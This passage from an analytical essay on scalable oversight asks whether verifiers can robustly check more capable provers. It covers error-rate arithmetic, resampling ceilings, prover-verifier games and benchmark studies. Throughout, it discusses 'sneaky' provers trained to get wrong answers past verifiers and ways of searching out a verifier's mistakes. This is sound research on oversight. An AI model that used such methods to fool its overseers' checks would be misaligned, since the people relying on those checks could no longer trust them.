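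Some right answers may have no supporting argument that a person could check. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts. The model may translate a sentence correctly using patterns across millions of other sentences, but have no such argument for its translation. A wrong translation could come with remarks about grammar and context that are as plausible as those for the right one. To accept the right translation and reject the wrong one, a verifier would probably have to learn much of what the translator learned.

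## Verifiers that are robust only in part

Someone who needs a document translated may be content with a verifier that passes few wrong translations, or one that her translator is unlikely to fool. Neither satisfies premise 2, which requires the verifier to reject every plausible argument for a wrong answer. If partly robust verifiers are good enough for most purposes, the argument about fully robust verifiers could be correct and still have little practical importance.

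A verifier may be partly robust because it has a low error rate, because provers lack the computing power to find arguments that fool it, or because it is not fooled by the arguments that one particular prover tends to write. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

### What a low error rate is worth

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 89% of the answers it accepts are right. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the verifier could have answered the questions itself.

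The same result follows from odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 30 to 70. Acceptance multiplies them by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

(30/70) × (0.90/0.05) ≈ 7.7, or 7.7 to 1.

For a given mix of right and wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones has the same ratio, 18, as one that accepts 90% and 5%. Again 89% of the answers it accepts are right, but it accepts a tenth as many.

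This explains why Leike thought *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, matters more than *recall*, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 0.05% of wrong ones would have a precision of 98.7%. The model would have to write about 37 answers for each one that passes, compared with about three for the original verifier, but writing extra answers may take little compute. Writing more answers can't make up for low precision, because the same share of accepted answers would still be wrong.

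These figures assume that the model submits whatever it happens to write. But a prover can keep submitting arguments for a wrong answer until one is accepted. If each wrong argument passes independently with probability ε, the error rate, then the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰.

| Error rate on wrong arguments | Chance that at least one of 100 passes | Attempts needed for an even chance |
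|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.994 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.634 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 693 |

A prover needs 1/ε attempts on average to get a wrong argument accepted, so lowering the error rate ε makes cheating take proportionally longer. Whether this deters the prover depends on its goal. Suppose a plausible wrong argument takes an hour to write and an honest solution takes 500 hours. If the goal is only to get an answer accepted, cheating is faster than solving the problem at an error rate of 5%, where it takes about 20 hours, but slower at 0.1%, where it takes about 1,000 hours. If the goal is to get a *wrong* answer accepted, the honest solution is no use, and the prover may be willing to spend the 1,000 hours.

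In practice, a verifier's errors are rarely independent. If its average error rate is 5%, every wrong argument might have a 5% chance of passing, or the verifier might accept any wrong argument on 5% of the questions and none on the rest. With 100 attempts per question, a prover would get a wrong argument accepted on 99.4% of questions in the first case and on 5% in the second. A test with one wrong argument per question would give the same error rate for both verifiers.

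### Resampling until something passes

A verifier's errors also harm searches that aren't designed to exploit them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied having a model write solutions until one passes a verifier. Some researchers hoped that a weak model with enough computing power could match a strong one this way. That could work with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong solution. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions, more attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of accepted solutions that are right.

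The verifier from the first example shows how low this ceiling can be. If a weak model has a 1% chance of answering each question correctly, only about 15% of the answers that pass will be right, however many times the model tries. A stronger model that is right 30% of the time does better with a single unchecked answer.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. The verifier was each collection's original unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The researchers counted a program that passed these tests as correct only if it also passed a much larger set. One exercise asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

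Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed. In many cases, a weaker model's passing programs were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The wrong programs that passed also broke style rules, such as those for naming variables, more often than the correct ones did. A verifier could use these violations to catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest prover could fix the style of its wrong programs.

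The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the verifier a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though they treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. More attempts can make results worse because a model usually solves the easy exercises within a few tries, and programs that pass on the remaining hard ones are more likely to be wrong. Results worsened much more slowly for some models than for others.

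If a wrong answer does r times as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on a verifier is beneficial on average only when the odds that an answer it accepts is right are better than r to 1. In the first example those odds are 7.7 to 1, so the verifier is worth using when r is 4, but using it does slightly more harm than good when r is 8.

The experiments covered only simple programs, and models have improved greatly since 2024. The ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, but it can be very high. If the verifier in the first example accepted 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, 99.7% of accepted answers would be right. Stroebl and colleagues agree with Leike that wrongly rejected answers matter less. They note that a verifier might reject every correct solution to some problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

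### Wrong arguments that nobody can find

A verifier that accepts some wrong arguments can still be safe to use if no prover can find them. Cryptographic argument systems, which Silvio Micali called "computationally sound proofs", work this way.

Suppose a prover has a million-line proof, written so that any error would show up in a large share of random checks, and the verifier wants to read only a few lines. If the prover could write those lines after learning which ones she had chosen, he could make them look right. So he must first send a short fingerprint of the whole proof, computed with a *hash function*. The verifier then chooses her lines, and he must show that the lines he sends belong to the proof with that fingerprint.

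A typical fingerprint has 256 bits. There are more possible texts than fingerprints, so some texts must share a fingerprint, and a prover who knew a suitable pair could cheat. But finding any pair with the same fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut for the best hash functions in use.

This verifier is not fully robust, because some arguments would fool it. Using it to solve problems by trying every possible string is also unsafe, because the search might find one of those false proofs first. But it is sound against every prover anyone expects to meet. Premise 2 is therefore too strong a requirement for this verifier and for any other whose mistakes are equally hard to find.

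Informal arguments currently offer no such protection. Cryptographers rely on mathematical problems that many capable people have tried and failed to solve quickly. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that convincing but wrong prose arguments are hard to find, and Kempe wrote one by accident. It is also awkward to assume a limit on the prover's computing power in AI oversight, where people want to check systems because the systems are more capable than they are.

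### A listener who can check one fact

Some verifiers make mistakes that a prover can't make more frequent by trying harder. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best rules for a listener who can check very little and faces a speaker who will say anything to persuade her. In one example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if his average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers.

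Let the applicant's score in each job be a number between 0 and 1, with all pairs of scores equally likely. The employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, her best strategy is to check the first job and hire him if that score is at least 1/2. She is then wrong a quarter of the time.

She can instead let him choose which job she checks. He will choose the better one, so she should set a higher standard. If she requires a score of at least t, where t is 1/2 or more, her chance of being wrong is

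(1 − t)² + ½(2t − 1)².

The first term is the chance that she hires an unqualified applicant with one high score, and the second is the chance that she rejects a qualified applicant with two middling ones. With t = 1/2, she is still wrong a quarter of the time. The best standard is t = 2/3, which reduces this to one sixth.

No rule can do better. Suppose a qualified applicant scored 0.6 in both jobs, and two unqualified applicants each scored 0.6 in a different one of the jobs and 0.27 in the other. If the employer would hire the qualified applicant after checking his first job, then the unqualified applicant with the same first score can make the same claims and get hired too. The same is true of the second job. Whatever rule she uses, her chances of being wrong about these three applicants add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein find enough separate groups of three like this to prove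 that every rule is wrong at least a sixth of the time. Like the earlier proof about verifiers that judge by appearance, theirs relies on cases the verifier can't tell apart, but it also gives the lowest possible error rate.

The employer does much better than chance without learning both scores. About 80% of the applicants she hires are qualified, compared with 75% if she ignores what they tell her. She wrongly hires 22% of unqualified applicants. This is higher than the other verifier's 5% error rate, but it already assumes that each applicant makes the best case he can, so a more persuasive applicant can't raise it. Someone who scored 0.7 and 0.1 gets past her every time, but someone who scored below 2/3 in both jobs never will, whatever he tells her.

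The listener can also do better by restricting which evidence counts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, consider five facts, each with an even chance of supporting the speaker's position. The listener wants to agree if at least three support it, but the speaker can show her only two. If any two supporting facts persuade her, she is wrong in the 10 of 32 possible cases where exactly two facts support him. If she numbers the facts from 1 to 5 and accepts only two neighbouring ones, she is wrong in 5 cases. In four of these, exactly two facts support him and they are neighbours. In the fifth, only facts 1, 3 and 5 support him, so he has no neighbouring pair to show.

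She can do better still by dividing the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requiring both facts to come from the same group. Any three supporting facts include two from one group, so she never rejects a justified request. She wrongly accepts only 4 of the 16 unjustified ones. This arbitrary-looking rule makes misleading evidence harder to supply and still excludes no honest speaker, much as a verifier might insist on long proofs if only short ones are easy to imitate.

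Choosing at random what to check sometimes helps as well. In another example from the 2004 paper, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can check only one testimony. Suppose each witness could say any of ten things, with all 100 combinations equally likely. The lawyer has to state both testimonies before the judge picks one at random. If the witnesses agree, he must misstate at least one testimony, and the judge catches him half the time. She is wrong in 5% of cases overall, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't use randomness. The 2006 paper shows that randomness doesn't help when the speaker chooses which evidence to present and the listener only decides whether it persuades her.

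These rules assume that the listener knows which cases are possible and how common they are, and that nobody can forge the evidence. Readers of philosophical arguments rarely know this much, so they can't calculate which rule is best or how often it will mislead them.

### Training verifiers against dishonest provers

Researchers can also try to train a good rule instead of calculating one. Anil and colleagues rewarded a verifier network for giving the right answer and a prover network for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not that was right. They proved that the outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover has to commit first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information in them to reject when the right answer is "no". They call this outcome "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading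 so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. If the verifier commits to its rule before either network sees the question, every equilibrium of the game is complete and sound.

They tested the method on two small tasks. In one, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of coloured squares containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover was trained to make it report the same colour every time. The prover learned to send the location of a plus in that colour if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most similar patch. The verifier learned to look at that location and base its answer on what was there.

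The researchers then stopped training the verifier, continued training the prover to fool it, and also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that would make the verifier output "yes". On a scale where 1 means that no false claim succeeded, the verifier scored 1.0 against the improved prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover scored 0 on both, although it had worked well with that prover. A verifier's success with one prover can therefore be no evidence that it will succeed with another.

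Anil and colleagues warn that their verifier may still accept some false proofs that are hard to find. Both tasks also favoured the verifier, because a dishonest prover couldn't fake the evidence. No message can put a blue plus in an image that doesn't have one. Premise 1 was already false for these tasks, so the results show that networks can learn to require such evidence where it exists, but not that it exists for informal arguments.

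Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to arguments in prose. They relaxed soundness to mean that a verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions found "through limited amounts of optimization". In each round, they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained the helpful and sneaky provers against it. The verifiers all started from the same model and differed only in the solutions they were trained on.

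To test whether the verifiers had become more robust, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. For two of the rewards, an attack succeeded once at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward was the verifier's score alone, and that attack succeeded once fewer than 20% of the solutions were right. Successful attacks took more training in later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's effective computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

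When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a more capable verifier isn't always harder to fool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness is just a matter of knowing the answers.

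The results don't establish soundness even against provers of the same type. Kirchner and colleagues write that their test attacks are "far from complete" and that they have no simple way to test every possible sneaky prover. They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the average score, so many individual wrong solutions could still pass when an attack failed. The finding that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed. All the problems were at grade-school level. Building the verifiers required the correct answer to every training problem, although the verifiers may not have had the answers to new problems in advance.

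Making solutions easier to check also made the helpful prover less accurate. According to Kim and Lee, it answered about 60% of the problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax* and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026, first training a solver purely for accuracy and then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer so that it could avoid it and argue for a wrong one.

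| Model | Correct answers on the test set |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round of training than in the first. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The solver's answer was also wrong in 43% of cases. Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, even the supposedly honest translator argues for a wrong answer in these cases, and the verifier has to notice the error.

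### A verifier that improves with its prover

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for much harder arguments. Their model writes competition proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the verifier scores each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The verifier has to find faults in the reasoning without a reference solution. It can't reject a bad proof by recognising that its conclusion is false, because a competition problem that asks for a proof usually states something true.

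Human experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the researchers rewarded the verifier for predicting those scores. The verifier could still earn this reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the flaw it reported. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's reports on test proofs, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

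As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. They report that checks showed good agreement with expert judgement. The procedure relies on Christiano's point that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

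For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then used the reports to write improved proofs, for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 examinations. Experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where it scored 118 out of 120 and the best human contestant scored 90. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed every examination, and the system usually identified real flaws in its attempts at the others.

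Each round could produce 512 new proofs, for a total of more than 8,000 on one problem. Running the verifier 64 times catches flaws that it detects only some of the time. If it had an independent 50% chance of detecting a particular flaw on each run, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. But if one flawed proof in 1,000 contained a flaw that the verifier could never detect, about eight of 8,000 flawed proofs would pass. The experts' verdicts suggest that such flaws are uncommon in competition proofs, or that the system usually finds a correct proof first. Even if every proof that passed was correct, 20 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

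This evidence also leaves open whether a verifier can be much weaker than the solver, because a single model wrote and checked the proofs in the competition tests. Being able to write proofs didn't automatically make the model a good judge of them. Earlier in training, the prover often rated its own proofs correct when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them, so the researchers taught it to judge by also rewarding it for reporting its errors. The prover had some incentive to exploit the verifier's mistakes, since its reward came from the verifier, but the researchers didn't train a prover to write wrong proofs on purpose, which might have exposed more of those mistakes. The verifier also graded the results on a separate set of 91 problems, so those scores can't reveal errors that it consistently misses.

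### Whether robustness helps by degrees

In the discussion of Leike's post, Christiano rejected the idea that an evaluator's skill makes no difference until it is "basically perfect". The calculations support him when the prover isn't searching for the verifier's mistakes. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 89% to 99.7%, and there is no sudden jump when the error rate reaches zero. Even when the prover does search, the same improvement means that blind trial and error takes 50 times as many attempts. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers also became gradually harder to attack.

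A sceptic can reply that a prover doesn't have to search blindly. If it learns from each verdict, it can concentrate on the kinds of argument that come closest to passing, so it may need far fewer than 1/ε attempts. Developers often train models on a verifier's verdicts, which rewards the models for whatever the verifier accepts. An error rate measured before training may then be a poor guide to how often the verifier errs on arguments the model writes afterwards. A stronger model may also find verifier mistakes that the test attacks missed, and Kirchner and colleagues' results give no upper limit on how many remain.

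The sceptic's reply is strongest when mistakes are scattered across the possible arguments, so that almost every question has some wrong argument that passes. Enough search will then find one, as with the 100 attempts at a 5% error rate. The reply is much weaker if the mistakes are confined to a few questions, as they are for Glazer and Rubinstein's employer, or if finding them would take more computing than any prover has. Developers can also make search harder by limiting how many arguments a prover may submit, choosing checks at random after the prover has committed to an answer, or keeping a second verifier out of training and using it only for the final decision. A second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

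How much robustness is enough also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose again that 30% of a system's alignment proposals are right and reviewers accept 90% of those. If adopting a bad proposal would do 1,000 times as much harm as a good one would do good, reviewers should rely on their verdicts only if they accept fewer than about one in 2,600 bad proposals. They would need evidence that this rate holds for the proposals the system writes after training on their verdicts, which a test on ordinary proposals can't provide. For a programming exercise where a mistake wastes a few minutes, the verifier with a 5% error rate may be adequate.

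## Measurements of whether checking ability follows solving ability

If robust checking requires knowing the right answer, language models should reliably check solutions only to problems they can solve. Several research groups have measured how closely the two abilities are related. A model that reliably told right solutions from wrong ones on problems it couldn't solve would count against the argument. The argument is consistent with a model solving problems but checking solutions to them badly, because knowing the answer could be necessary for robust checking without being enough.

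These measurements test the argument only indirectly, because none of the models is a fully robust verifier. A typical experiment estimates the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong solution,

Pr[V(x, a, w) = 1, given that a ≠ f(x)],

when other models wrote the solutions in the ordinary way. This is an *average-case* error rate. Soundness is a *worst-case* condition, which a single accepted argument for a wrong answer violates. A model could reject 99% of the wrong solutions in a test and still have some wrong argument that it would accept on every question. A high score therefore can't show that a model robustly checks what it can't solve, although a low score does show that the model isn't robust.

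A correlation between solving and checking also wouldn't show that one requires the other. Learning algebra makes someone better at solving equations and at spotting mistakes in other people's solutions, even if she never solves those equations herself.

### Solvers that check badly

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models from 2024 and 2025, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, as both solvers and verifiers. The 4,444 problems came from 12 collections and covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models. To verify a solution, a model reasoned about it in writing and then judged it correct or incorrect, without seeing the right answer.

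A verifier that accepts everything gets a good score if most of the solutions are right, so the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right solutions that a verifier accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Accepting everything gives 50%, and so does tossing a coin.

Better solvers were generally better verifiers, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and verifying ability was above 0.9. On hard problems, verifiers that solved more of them were barely better at checking. Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025) both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

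To see whether any of this checking goes beyond solving, we can compare it with a verifier that ignores the argument, solves the problem and accepts only its own answer. If it solves a problem with probability s, it accepts a right solution with probability s. It accepts a wrong solution only when it has reached the same wrong answer. Its balanced accuracy is therefore s if its wrong answers always match the ones it is checking, and (1 + s)/2 if they never do. The table compares this range with approximate results that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics.

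| Model and problems | Solves alone | Balanced accuracy as a verifier | Range for solving and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024), hard | 40% | 70% | 40–70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025), hard | 60% | 70% | 60–80% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025), medium | 80% | 75% | 80–90% |

None of these scores is higher than solving alone could produce, so they give no evidence of a generator–verifier gap. On the medium problems, Qwen3-32B would probably have done better by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. A solver can always verify this way, but a model that reads the argument may accept a wrong answer it would not have reached alone.

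The models often worked out their own solution as part of checking. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, its own working contained a mistake about 39% of the time, according to another model used to classify the errors. Checking a solution against one's own answer can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones. It rejects every correct solution and accepts a wrong one whenever their answers match, which happens half the time if the choices are random, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten possible answers, the same verifier would score about 44%, because wrong answers would match less often. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain scores below 50% on hard reasoning questions with few options.

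So part of the correlation may arise because models check by solving. This fits premise 3, but it doesn't show that they couldn't check another way. A verifier that looked only for steps that don't follow might do better on these questions.

Knowing a correct solution doesn't necessarily help a model find what is wrong with another one. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collected 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests in 2024 and early 2025. For each program, a model had to supply a valid input that would make it give the wrong output. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs when it saw only the problem and the wrong program, and on 9.3% when it was also given a correct program.

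Sinha and colleagues estimated from contest ratings that the same model could have solved about 49% of the problems from scratch, but they didn't have it attempt them. Under the rating formula, a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating and about a 9% chance of solving one rated 400 points higher. The estimate could be well off, but probably not by enough to remove the difference.

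A correct program is less useful here than a correct number would be, because two programs can look completely different and both be right. Comparing them line by line settles little, so the model has to find an input on which their outputs differ. The researchers had also removed programs that failed on randomly generated inputs, which left the ones whose faults are hard to trigger. A model might correctly conclude that a program is wrong and still be unable to produce the input that the test required as proof, so 9% is not the rate at which it would have noticed the errors.

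Success also depended on the search method. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, found a failing input for 2.4% of the programs when simply asked for one. It found one for 15.1% when it instead wrote a program to generate many inputs and had a correct program for comparing the outputs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 9.9% with the second method, although its estimated solving rate from the rating formula was 44%, compared with 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The better solver was therefore worse at refuting wrong programs, even though both models had the correct ones. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the low success rates are probably out of date.

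Good solvers can also be poor judges of their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from 2024 and 2025 on nine tasks. It measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of answers accepted by the verifier that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 30% of all answers and 89% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 59 percentage points.

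A positive gain doesn't by itself show that checking is easier than solving. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. If it solves the question twice and keeps the answer only when both attempts agree, the share of kept answers that are right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%.

This gives a gain of nine points from solving alone.

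Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. But better solvers also accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or closely related models had written. Verifiers from other families helped more, and they helped most when the two models tended to write dissimilar solutions. A verifier that shares the solver's misconceptions will miss the errors those misconceptions cause, even if it can solve many other problems.

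### Checking what a model cannot solve

How much a verifier helps also depends on the kind of task. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verifiers did best relative to solvers on sudoku, 3SAT and two collections of school mathematics problems, and worse on general knowledge, specialist science questions and matrix multiplication. This is roughly what we would expect if certificates matter. A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but the answer "Canberra" contains no evidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

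School mathematics is a less obvious case because the answer is usually just a number, which by itself gives no evidence that it is correct. But a verifier can often check the number easily by substituting it into the question. Suppose Anna is twice as old as Ben and their ages add up to 36. If the answer is that Anna is 24, then Ben must be 12, and the ages do add up to 36. The written steps may also help.

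Freivalds's method of random checks is a shortcut for checking matrix products, although Lu and colleagues write that these products offer "no such shortcut". Multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices by the usual method takes 8,000 multiplications of single numbers, while five of Freivalds's checks take 2,000, plus some additions. For 3 × 3 matrices, the usual method takes 27 and the five checks take 45, so the shortcut helps only with larger matrices. The models may therefore have done poorly on this task because they didn't use the shortcut, or because the matrices were too small for it to help. Their results don't show that matrix products are inherently as hard to check as to compute.

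Proofs provide a better test, because a verifier can't check a proof by comparing its conclusion with a known answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three models from 2025 wrote the solutions: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

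Each of the three models was right more often when judging its own steps than when writing them. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a verifier that accepts every step would get the same score as the writer. If six of ten steps are right, accepting all ten gives six right verdicts. To beat the writer on this measure, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones, which requires some ability to check, but much less than the comparison suggests.

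Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. As a verifier, it accepted about 98% of the entirely correct solutions in the collection and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones, so it had some ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones on problems it usually couldn't solve. But the mistakes it caught were mostly in its own solutions, and it did badly on those of the two stronger models. It would therefore have been much less useful for supervising a stronger model than these averages suggest.

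Among the 23 general-purpose language models that the researchers tested as verifiers, those better at mathematics were generally better at verifying. The weaker verifiers failed by accepting almost every step. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, accepted about 98% of the right steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some minimum level of solving ability may be necessary. That seems plausible, since a reader who doesn't understand a theorem can hardly tell whether someone has misapplied it. But understanding the theorems in a proof takes much less ability than finding the proof.

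Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adapted ideas from their work on human reviewers to pairs of language models in which the verifier can question the prover. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim it finds least convincing, which the prover must then defend. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

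The questions came from two sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which non-experts find difficult even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam covers a wider range of expert knowledge and is harder. The last column shows how much the verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right. A factor of 1 means the verifier's verdicts give no information about whether answers are right.

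| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right overall | Right among accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 76.8% | 84.2% | × 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 77.8% | 97.6% | × 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 20.1% | 15.2% | × 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Last Exam | 40.0% | 41.4% | × 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 45.6% | 59.0% | × 1.7 |

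On the harder exam, acceptance by the two weaker verifiers was little or no evidence that an answer was right. The answers Haiku 4.5 accepted were even less likely to be right than those it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues think it challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, so the exam isn't beyond all verifiers. Its verdicts changed the odds that an answer was right about as much as Haiku's did on GPQA. Haiku's accepted answers on GPQA were right far more often, but mainly because the prover was usually right there to begin with.

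These results fit the prediction that verifiers fail when the questions are too hard for them, but the provers changed along with the verifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's ability. GPT-5.4-mini's chemistry results are the strongest hint that a verifier can check answers it doesn't know. It accepted only about 15 of 93 answers, all of them right, while about 54% of the other answers were right. Sedoc and colleagues explain that a verifier that doesn't know the answer can still expose an error in a long derivation by asking how one step follows from another. Confirming that this happened would require knowing which of the 15 questions GPT-5.4-mini could have answered alone.

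### Rejecting a solution for the right reason

A verifier can reject a wrong solution because it found the flaw, because it reached a different answer, or because it mistook a correct step for an error. All three count as correct rejections in most experiments, but only finding the flaw is direct evidence against premise 3. A verifier that mistakes correct steps for errors will score well as long as most of the solutions it reads are wrong.

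Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that research on overseeing AI systems has paid too little attention to this difference. If we know only that judges reached the right verdict, we have less reason to expect them to do so on new problems. The researchers therefore assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors. On some tasks, experts were better critics than the best models available in early 2025.

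The olympiad proofs also allow this kind of comparison. Pandit and colleagues tested whether a verifier rejected a flawed solution and, separately, whether the first step it marked as wrong was the first real mistake. They report two kinds of average for each test, which are enough to calculate the underlying rates.

| Verifier (all 2025) | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where it found the first mistake |
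|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |

GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in about 28% of those rejections it marked the wrong step as the first mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was about 59%. A verifier that missed the first mistake may still have had a good reason to reject the solution, such as a later mistake or a false claim that followed from the first one. But if it marked an earlier, correct step, its reason was at least partly wrong.

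The difference matters for debate and similar methods, where a person has to confirm the reported flaw. When GPT-5 classifies a proof as wrong, it is usually right, but it correctly locates the first error in about two thirds of flawed proofs. A person who finds that the reported flaw isn't real might dismiss a justified rejection. Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier to catch such false reports.

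However, GPT-5 located the first mistake in a difficult proof in about two thirds of cases. Locating a mistake, as Heawood did in Kempe's proof, doesn't require knowing a correct proof. GPT-5 may have been able to solve many of these problems, so the table doesn't show how often it located a mistake when it couldn't have solved the problem itself.

### Ordinary mistakes and chosen ones

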